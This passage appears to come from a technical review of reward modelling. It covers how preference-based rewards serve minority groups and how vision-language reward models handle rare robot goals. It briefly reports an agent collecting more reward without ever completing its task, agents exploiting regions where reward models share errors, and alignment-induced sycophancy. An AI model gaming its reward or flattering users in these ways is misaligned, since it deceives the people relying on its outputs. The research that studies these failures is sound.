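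The rule also requires comparing scores between groups, but pairwise choices don't put different groups' scores on a common scale, just as they don't for different prompts. Developers therefore have to choose a scale by convention, and their choice can determine which group counts as the worst off. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) compares each group's welfare with a benchmark specific to that group instead of looking for the lowest score.

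### Small groups have few comparisons

A separate reward for a minority is accurate only if there is enough data to learn it from. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film review test with minorities of different sizes. The MaxMin method served both groups about equally well only when the minority was at least about 20%. With smaller minorities, it had too few comparisons to fit a good reward model, so it optimised a poor estimate of what they wanted.

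The statistical error in a group's reward falls roughly with $1/\sqrt{N_u}$, where $N_u$ is the number of comparisons from that group. A group with 4% as much data as another has about five times the error. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore write the parameters of each group's reward as

$$\theta_u=\mathbf{B}\,\mathbf{w}_u .$$

The method learns the matrix $\mathbf{B}$, which describes traits that people may value, such as politeness or brevity, from everyone's comparisons. Only the weights $\mathbf{w}_u$ are specific to the group. If the model computes 4,096 features and there are 10 traits, the minority's data has to determine 10 numbers instead of 4,096. In experiments, this raised win rates by up to 20% compared with MaxMin.

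However, the majority supplies most of the data for the traits, so the shared traits may leave out something only the minority cares about, such as whether a dish contains fish stock. If they do, no choice of weights can express that preference.

The same shortage is more extreme for rewards fitted to individuals. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes fitting a separate model to each user's few comparisons as infeasible. Most methods therefore represent each user with a few numbers within a shared model.

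So far, these methods haven't clearly outperformed good general models. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) pairs an answer that meets a particular user's stated criteria with one written to avoid them. Without any information about the user, Gemini 3 Flash chose the right answer in 72–76% of cases, depending on the topic. Five reward models fine-tuned on preference data, most of them designed for personalisation, scored between 49% and 68%. The comparison is a little unfair to them, because the dataset has only one question per user and some of the methods expect several.

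Gemini could beat chance without knowing the user because many personal criteria overlap with what most people want. The answers that met the criteria also scored higher on general helpfulness, about 4.9 out of 5 compared with 4.4. Giving standard reward models the user's raw history made them less accurate, probably because they hadn't been trained to use it.

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) used real annotators from seven countries, including Chile, South Africa and Israel. Before fine-tuning, an existing reward model agreed with a country's annotators on 58.6% of pairs on average. Fine-tuning on the country's own comparisons raised this to 62.1%, and the best version of a new method called SCPO raised it to 63.4%.

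The results look much worse on the pairs where annotators disagreed with the original model. Ordinary fine-tuning matched the annotators' preferences on only 27.4% of these, and the best version of SCPO on 28.7%. So even a reward model tuned for one country mostly kept the original model's preferences when those conflicted with the annotators'.

This is partly deliberate. SCPO first drops comparisons on which the annotators already agree with the original model. It then gives each remaining comparison the weight

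$$W=\min\!\big(1,\;e^{(r_0(y_+)-r_0(y_-))/\beta}\big),$$

where $r_0$ is the original model's score, $y_+$ the response that the annotator chose and $y_-$ the one the annotator rejected. If the original model prefers the rejected response by three points and $\beta=1$, the comparison counts for only 5%.

Oh and colleagues reason that a very strong disagreement is more likely to be an error or an extreme view. That reasoning makes sense for careless clicks, but a vegetarian's rejection of a popular meat dish would look the same. Dropping the weights doesn't easily fix this. When the researchers trained only on the disagreements and weighted them all equally, accuracy on disputed pairs rose to 63.0%, but accuracy on all pairs fell to 46.9%.

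### Whose opinions get high scores

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven open reward models with the opinions of 60 groups of Americans, taken from surveys by the Pew Research Center. For each of 493 questions, the reward model scored every answer option, and a softmax turned the scores into shares. The agreement between a model M and a group G is

$$\mathcal{A}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\left(1-\frac{W\big(D_M(q),D_G(q)\big)}{N_q-1}\right),$$

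where $Q$ is the set of questions, $D_M$ and $D_G$ are the model's and the group's shares, and $N_q$ is the number of options. $W$ is how far, on average, answers would have to move along the scale to turn one set of shares into the other. An agreement of 1 means that the shares are identical.

The models aligned best with people from the American South and people with less formal education, and less well with some religious groups and people at the political extremes. The order of the groups was fairly similar across all seven models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. If the models simply reflected whoever writes most on the web, they would probably align best with more educated groups.

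The measure may explain part of this pattern. Suppose 60% of a group say yes and 40% say no. A reward model that gives both answers the same score has an agreement of 0.90 with this group. A model that scores "yes" three points higher has an agreement of only 0.65, although it ranks the answers as the group does. Groups with evenly divided opinions may therefore look well represented by models that barely distinguish between the answers, even though training depends mainly on which answer scores higher.

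Elle also tested whether a prompt can make a reward model agree more with a group. The prompts described a person from the group, told the model to answer as a member, or included a survey question and answer that revealed membership. The effects were tiny, with sizes between 0.064 and 0.148, and most models agreed with the groups more without the prompts. It is unclear whether the models lacked information about the groups or didn't use it.

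These models are old and mostly small, and Elle gathered most of the data in 2024. Newer LLM judges may respond more to such descriptions. The prompts were also vague. "I was born as a female" gives a model little information for choosing an answer, whereas "I don't eat meat" rules out particular answers.

Better general performance doesn't remove every bias. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) compared 24 reward models and found that those that scored higher on a standard benchmark favoured fewer stereotypes about race and religion, but not fewer about gender or professions.

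### Values that nobody voted for

Both the annotators and the base model influence which answer a reward model prefers. Christian and colleagues followed up their finding about "Love" and "Freedom" by training their own reward models from small versions of Gemma and Llama, using identical comparisons and settings for both. With about 77,000 comparisons, the difference in how the two ranked words for relationships and achievement narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed about the same.

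In these experiments, training on more data made the Gemma and Llama models more alike, though it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to bring them close together. Which of two datasets the comparisons came from mattered little. But a model built on Qwen still differed from both after 100,000 comparisons. A Gemma and Llama pair that other researchers had trained on over 630,000 comparisons also differed strikingly, perhaps because the training method was designed to preserve more of the underlying language model.

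Small groups can't supply data on this scale. PRISM, the dataset behind the seven country models, contains only about 8,000 conversations (about 27,000 turns) across all countries. A reward model fitted to one group's few comparisons may therefore keep more of the base model's values than one fitted to everyone's. The developer would then be replacing the majority's preferences partly with the group's and partly with values Gemma or Llama picked up in pretraining. This is an inference, because Christian and colleagues varied the amount of data but not whose data it was, and they tested one-word answers.

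### One reward or several?

One argument for a single reward is that some standards should apply to everyone. *Position* (2026), which argues that AI should follow people's aspirations and not their flaws, agrees that averaging everyone's preferences is a bad idea. But it proposes that developers first set a non-negotiable floor and allow for different values only above it, and it acknowledges that this rules out many preferences people really have. The CARB results suggest that a shared floor is technically feasible, since reward models did well on safety in all ten cultures.

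A safety floor can't be used to choose between two lunches, though, because both meals are safe. It also matters who sets the floor. If developers fit it to the majority's preference comparisons, it can reflect the majority's habits, which may be why some reward models score the names of certain minority groups so low.

*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) argues for several rewards because a single one creates a "Tyranny of the Majority". The 80/20 example supports this, but only when the reward model can't distinguish between the two groups of users. A single reward model that uses information about the user well could serve both groups as well as two separate models could. The results of Elle and of Ma and colleagues suggest that many reward models don't yet use this information well.

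Separate rewards have problems beyond the shortage of data. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) reports that aligning a model with a group's opinions also changes how sycophantic it is, in ways that differ between groups. Some of these changes cancel out in an average, so they may not show up in a single overall score. The study's training data also treated every answer except a group's most popular one as wrong, including some that a large minority had chosen, so the 80/20 problem recurs within the group. Dividing the group further would help, but each part would have even fewer comparisons.

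*Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) studies how to allocate a limited budget for human feedback. Maximising the average benefit can leave a subgroup's requirements unmet even when the budget could have covered everyone's. In such cases, giving that subgroup more weight is easy to justify, whatever one's view on trading off majority and minority preferences, because everyone's requirements can still be met.

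Using several rewards seems most justified when people's wishes conflict, all of them are harmless, and the system can identify who is asking. Lunch meets all three conditions. But a separate reward can't make up for missing knowledge. A personal reward model for the workshop's vegetarian would still rate the soup as acceptable if it failed to detect that the stock contains fish.

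## Finding weakly specified goals and adding the missing information

A reward model that can't detect fish stock still gives the soup a score that looks like any other, so someone has to notice that information is missing before adding it. (If the model detects the fish and still ranks the soup higher, the group rewards described earlier are a better remedy.) One possible warning sign is the reward model's uncertainty, which a developer can estimate without any labels for the new goal.

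### Uncertainty as a warning

The most common way to estimate uncertainty is to train several reward models and see how far their scores differ. Full copies of a large model are expensive, so developers often attach several small output networks, called heads, to one pretrained model and start each from different random values. If head $k$ gives a response the score $r_k$, the reward and its uncertainty are the mean and standard deviation over the $K$ heads:

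$$\bar r=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k,\qquad u=\sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(r_k-\bar r)^2}.$$

*RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of such methods, gives each score an interval $\bar r\pm\beta u$ and counts a verdict as confident if the two responses' intervals don't overlap. Suppose $\beta=2$, the vegetarian lunch scores 2.0, and the fish soup scores 1.6. If $u$ is 0.05 for both, the intervals are 1.9–2.1 and 1.5–1.7, so the verdict is confident. If $u$ is 0.2 for both, the intervals overlap, and the developer could ask a person.

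Reward heads can disagree a lot even when trained on the same data. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten heads on a small Gemma model gave substantially different scores to the same responses.

Another method needs only one head and measures how well the training comparisons cover the response in question. Let $z$ be the vector that the pretrained model makes of a prompt and response. The uncertainty is

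$$u=\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1}z},\qquad H=\lambda I+\sum_i (z_i^+-z_i^-)(z_i^+-z_i^-)^\top,$$

where the sum runs over the training comparisons, $z_i^+$ and $z_i^-$ are the vectors of the preferred and rejected responses, and $\lambda$ is a constant. In the simplest case, $\lambda=1$, $z$ has length one, and $n$ comparisons differ by one unit in exactly the direction of $z$, while the rest tell us nothing about it. Then $u=1/\sqrt{1+n}$, which is 0.33 after 8 comparisons and 0.01 after 9,999. A goal that annotators seldom saw therefore gets a high uncertainty, as it should.

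But $n$ counts human comparisons, not web pages, and $z$ comes from the pretrained model. If that model gives an ocarina almost the same vector as a flute, and the comparisons include many flutes, the uncertainty will be low for the ocarina too.

### Confident mistakes

Disagreement within an ensemble may be a poor guide to where language reward models are wrong. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) found that it was only weakly correlated with the models' actual errors, and that using it to choose which comparisons to label was no better than choosing at random. They suspect the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) describes how training can make the problem worse, as an agent can move towards responses far from the training data, where all the reward models make the same mistake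 and their disagreement stays low.

Ensemble members with different pretraining might help, but probably less for rare goals than for common ones, because the same concepts tend to be rare in every web crawl.

The newer *RewardUQ* tests four methods on three sets of comparisons, using models with up to 32 billion parameters. No method was best throughout, and the choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that leave the pretrained model unchanged did much better when it was already a reward model. Larger models brought diminishing gains, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. They did not train any agents or sort the prompts by rarity, so it is still unknown whether a high $u$ would single out rare goals.

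A VLM's abstentions can also be a warning sign. *SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asks a VLM to describe two clips of a robot separately, then say which shows more progress or that it sees no clear difference. The more the clips differed visually, the less often the VLM abstained and the more accurate its answers were. An abstention is therefore a sign that the clips look similar, which can happen even when the goal is familiar, such as when a mug is just above the shelf instead of on it.

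SPEAR trains a small network to predict abstentions and favours pairs that the VLM is likely to answer. It also starts the agent on a rough reward that the VLM writes as code. It averaged a success rate of 88.2% on six simulated tasks, compared with 65.3% for an earlier method that also uses VLM preferences. But this way of choosing pairs could backfire for a rare goal. If the VLM keeps abstaining on pairs that require telling an ocarina from a flute, SPEAR will learn to stop choosing them, and the reward model will never learn the difference. It would be better to send those pairs to a person.

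Zhang and colleagues call for benchmarks that test whether a model detects when it can't judge progress, because a model that is always confident can be unsafe even if its average error is low.

### An audit that isolates rarity

To test whether rare goals get worse rewards, a developer has to separate rarity from difficulty. An audit could start by counting how often candidate goals appear in web captions and pictures, as Udandarao and colleagues did. It would then pair each rare goal with a common one that is equally hard to judge by eye. For example, it might pair "put the letter opener in the drawer" with "put the screwdriver in the drawer". The near misses would be putting away a table knife instead of the letter opener, and a chisel instead of the screwdriver. The robot, camera and movements should be the same for both goals.

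Wu and colleagues found that visual similarity alone lowers accuracy, which is why this matching is necessary. The measure of difficulty should come from people rather than from the similarity of CLIP vectors, because CLIP may place two rare objects close together simply for having seen few examples of either. People could look at a reference photograph of each object and then try to tell successes from near misses. The audit would keep only the pairs in which people are equally accurate on both goals.

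People who know the objects would then label successes and near misses by hand, without seeing the model's scores. Rocamonde and colleagues labelled goal and non-goal states for their humanoid in a similar way on a small scale, but they used a single rater and acknowledge that this might introduce bias. Two or three independent raters would be safer.

The audit should apply one threshold to all goals. For each group of goals, it should report false negatives among the successes and false positives among the near misses. Overall accuracy could hide a difference, because a model that is too strict with rare goals can have the same accuracy as one that is too lenient with them. Pairwise accuracy within each goal is also worth reporting, since it shows whether a separate threshold for that goal would solve the problem.

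How many cases does this take? Suppose the model is right about 90% of common cases and 80% of rare ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level, each group needs

$$n=\frac{\Big(1.96\sqrt{2\,\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\Big)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}\approx 199$$

independent cases, where $p_1=0.9$, $p_2=0.8$ and $\bar p=0.85$. Detecting an equally large difference in each error type takes about 200 successes and 200 near misses per group, or 800 clips in all.

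Errors on clips of the same goal aren't independent, though. If the model can't recognize a letter opener, it will probably get most of the letter opener clips wrong. With $m$ clips per goal and a correlation of $\rho$ between their errors, the required number of clips grows by a factor of $1+(m-1)\rho$. The table applies this factor to one error type, using an invented value of $\rho=0.3$.

| Clips per goal | Goals per group | Clips per group |
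|---|---|---|
| 1 | 199 | 199 |
| 10 | 74 | 740 |
| 50 | 63 | 3,150 |

Adding more clips of the same goals soon stops helping, and at least 60 goals per group would be needed however many clips were used. Comparing the matched goals pair by pair could reduce that number somewhat. Even so, auditing three or four rare objects can't show much about rare goals in general.

The same clips can test whether high uncertainty is a reliable warning of errors. If most errors on rare goals come with high uncertainty, a developer can find them and ask for help. If the model is usually confident when it is wrong, the developer will need labels to find the errors.

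### A longer description

The cheapest remedy is to describe the goal in words that the model knows better. Replacing a name with a common synonym, as in REAL-Prompt, is the simplest version. If there is no better-known name, the user can list features instead. *Helping CLIP See Both the Forest and the Trees* (2025) gives the standard procedure for CLIP, which adds each of several descriptions $d$ to the prompt for a class $c$ and averages the similarities to a picture $x$:

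$$S_c(x)=\frac{1}{|D_c|}\sum_{d\in D_c}\phi\big([\text{prompt}_c,d],x\big),$$

where $D_c$ is the set of descriptions and $\phi$ the cosine similarity.

A good description concentrates on what distinguishes the goal from the most likely mistake. Suppose "an egg-shaped clay instrument" has a similarity of 0.27 to the ocarina and 0.22 to the flute, while "a wind instrument with finger holes" has 0.26 and 0.28 (invented numbers). The first description alone gives a reward gap of 0.05, but averaging the two reduces the gap to 0.015. The user may have to tell the developer what the most likely mistake is. Writing a description takes a few minutes and adds almost no computation to training.

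A program can also search for a better description. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, start with a plain instruction and a few demonstrations in which someone has marked the moment of success. They cut every demonstration into clips that end at different points, so that most clips show an unfinished task. One VLM judges the clips, and a second VLM sees some of its mistakes and rewrites the instruction. The program keeps the new wording if it raises

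$$\text{TNR}+0.01\times\text{TPR},$$

where TNR is the share of unfinished clips that the judge rejects and TPR the share of finished ones that it accepts. This repeats 100 times per search, all before the agent starts training.

The weights penalize accepting unfinished clips so heavily that an instruction that leads the judge to reject every clip scores 1.00, while one that leads it to accept every success and 2% of the unfinished clips scores 0.99. Gumbsch and colleagues found that the search could get stuck on instructions that never give a reward, so they run it several times and keep the best result.

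With the plain instruction, an agent learning to assemble a nut in simulation collected more and more reward without ever succeeding. Agents trained with the rewritten instructions did better in the simulated tasks than agents trained with other VLM rewards. The method also let a real robot learn to put a lid on a pot with rewards from a VLM alone.

Pots and lids are common, however, and the method has a weakness that would matter more for rare goals. All its examples of failure are unfinished versions of the right task, so a set of ocarina demonstrations wouldn't teach the program to rule out the flute. Someone would have to add clips of the flute, or relabel successes at other tasks as failures, as Lee and colleagues did.

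### Asking the user

The system could get the missing details by asking the user questions, so that the user doesn't have to guess which details to include. It might show two pictures from early attempts and ask which is closer to the goal and what is wrong with the other one. It would then add the answer, perhaps "that's a flute, mine is round", to the description. This takes a few minutes of the user's time and some development work.

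Rocamonde and colleagues write the reward as $R(s)=\text{VLM}(l,\psi(s),c)$, where $l$ is the instruction, $\psi(s)$ is the picture, and $c$ is optional context, which could come from a conversation. Their CLIP experiments don't use this context, so they provide no evidence about how much a conversation helps with either common or rare goals.

Given the overconfidence that Zhou and colleagues found, a dialogue that starts only when the model is unsure would often not start. Showing every user a pair of pictures before training would be safer, but it would also bother people who only want something common, such as a mug.

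### A goal image

If the model handles a word in the goal poorly, a user can specify the goal with a photograph instead. For example, the user puts an ocarina on the shelf and photographs it, and the reward becomes the similarity between this photograph and the robot's current view. This requires someone to be able to produce the finished state first, which is easy for an object on a shelf but harder for a house.

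Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, provide some evidence from 50 collections of robot videos. They tested whether scores from LIV, the image-text model in FuRL, rise as a task progresses. The order of the scores was close to random with language goals and much better with image goals. However, they used image goals only for collections without written instructions, so the two results come from different videos. The goal image was also the last frame of the video being scored. A photograph from another day, with different lighting and surrounding objects, would be a harder test, and Zhang and colleagues warn that goal images are sensitive to such changes.

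An image may not make up for missing knowledge either. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) finds that VLMs often match objects across pictures by naming them, and do worse with shapes they have no name for. After a small Qwen model was fine-tuned to call unfamiliar squiggles by ordinary names such as "cup" or "anchor", it matched them correctly 86.0% of the time, closing the gap with shapes it already knew. A VLM that calls both instruments "a flute" might therefore accept the wrong one even when given a photograph of the right one. The experiment used drawn shapes, and teaching a name required fine-tuning, which most users can't do.

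### A single demonstration

A video shows the movement as well as the result. *RoboCLIP* (Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses a model pretrained on instructional videos of people to turn one demonstration video into a vector $\mathbf z^d$. At the end of each attempt, the same model turns a video of the robot's attempt into $\mathbf z^v$, and the agent receives $\mathbf z^d\cdot\mathbf z^v$ as its reward. The demonstration can be a robot recording, a phone video of a person, or an animation.

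Agents trained with this reward did two to three times as well as agents trained with two older imitation methods on the same single demonstration. In a simulated kitchen that the video model did not match well with text, the agent still learned to move a kettle and open two cabinets from a demonstration in the same kitchen. This result is the most relevant to rare goals because it shows that a video can be useful even when the model has no good link between the words and the scene.

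A demonstration can also teach the agent unwanted movements. In one, the robot twirled its wrist while opening a cabinet. The agent copied the twirl, missed the handle and pushed the door open near the hinge. If the reward captures movement better than objects, it might well be high even when the robot uses the same movement to pick up a flute instead of the ocarina. Sontakke and colleagues did not test this. Adding more demonstrations made the results worse, perhaps because the average of several video vectors need not correspond to any successful attempt.

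They also chose the best version of each agent using the true reward. Someone with an unusual goal would not have that reward and would have to watch the robot instead. Still, one phone video is much easier to provide than the demonstrations needed to train a reward model. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) cites one such training method that needs over 200 hours of demonstrations for tasks like folding a T-shirt.

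### Examples in the prompt

A VLM that can read long inputs can use a demonstration without further training. In Generative Value Learning (GVL), Ma and colleagues give Gemini 1.5 Pro the frames of a video in random order, with only the first frame marked, and ask what percentage of the task is complete in each. Without the shuffling, the model tends to produce steadily rising percentages whatever the video shows. To add a demonstration, they put another shuffled video, labeled with the correct percentages, before the question.

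A rank correlation of 1 means the model's percentages put the frames in their true order. On 250 difficult tasks for a two-armed robot, the median correlation was 0.12 without an example and 0.37 with one example of the same task. On a subset of 13 tasks, the average kept rising with up to five examples. Videos of people doing the tasks also helped, so the user may not need to operate a robot to provide examples.

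In a separate test on simulated tasks, GVL classified attempts as successes if the correlation was above 0.5. Giving it one example raised precision from 0.71 to 0.85, while recall stayed about the same (0.71 and 0.70). Rare goals need this kind of improvement because false positives do more damage when successes are rare. But Ma and colleagues didn't sort their tasks by rarity. Putting the frames in the correct order also doesn't prove that the robot handled the right object, since a video of it shelving a flute by mistake would have a clear beginning and end too.

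A low correlation can serve as a warning before training. Ma and colleagues used GVL's scores to weight the training data for seven tasks on a real robot. On the two tasks where the correlation was below 0.2, the robot did worse than it did without the scores. On the other five, it did as well or better. With only ten trials per task, this evidence is suggestive at most, but the check takes little effort. If a VLM can't put the frames of the user's own successful video in order, its rewards for that goal are probably poor.

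### Human labels where they are needed most

All these methods leave some mistakes, which a person can correct by comparing the agent's attempts, but someone or something has to choose which attempts to show. In *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026), LIV compares most pairs of clips, and an oracle, which can be a person or a large VLM, compares the uncertain ones. A separate reward model learns from both kinds of label.

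Let $q$ be the probability that the reward model gives to LIV's choice. The program accepts the choice if $-\ln q$ is below a threshold that changes during training, and reverses it if $-\ln q$ is above 6.9 ($q$ below about 0.001). It treats the pairs in between as uncertain and sends up to 32 of every 128 new pairs to the oracle. The oracle's answers also train small extra layers on top of LIV.

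On most of the eight simulated tasks, the method needed half as many oracle labels as a standard method that uses no LIV labels, and on opening a drawer it needed 80% fewer. Choosing pairs at random worked less well, contrary to what Gleave and Irving found for language models. This may be because the reward model here uses the simulator's state while LIV uses pictures, so they are less likely to make the same mistakes.

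The tasks involve doors, drawers, windows and buttons, so the method has not been tested on a rare goal. On such a goal, it could miss the pairs that LIV ranks wrongly. If LIV always ranks the flute higher and the reward model has learned the same ranking, $q$ is high and the method does not query the user. An earlier version of the method, *Preference VLM* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2025), shows how this can happen. It matched a standard method that used 2,000 human labels while using only 1,000, but when it had none, its filtering failed and amplified LIV's errors.

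The labels have to come from someone who can tell an ocarina from a flute, usually the user or a colleague. At ten seconds each, 1,000 comparisons take almost three hours. An LIV model that had already learned one task needed only a quarter as many labels for a related one, so labeling may be worthwhile for someone with several similar goals.

A developer can reduce the risk of confident mistakes by also asking the user about some pairs on which LIV and the reward model agree. If both are wrong about 5% of these pairs, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of containing at least one mistake. Judging the sample takes the user another ten minutes.
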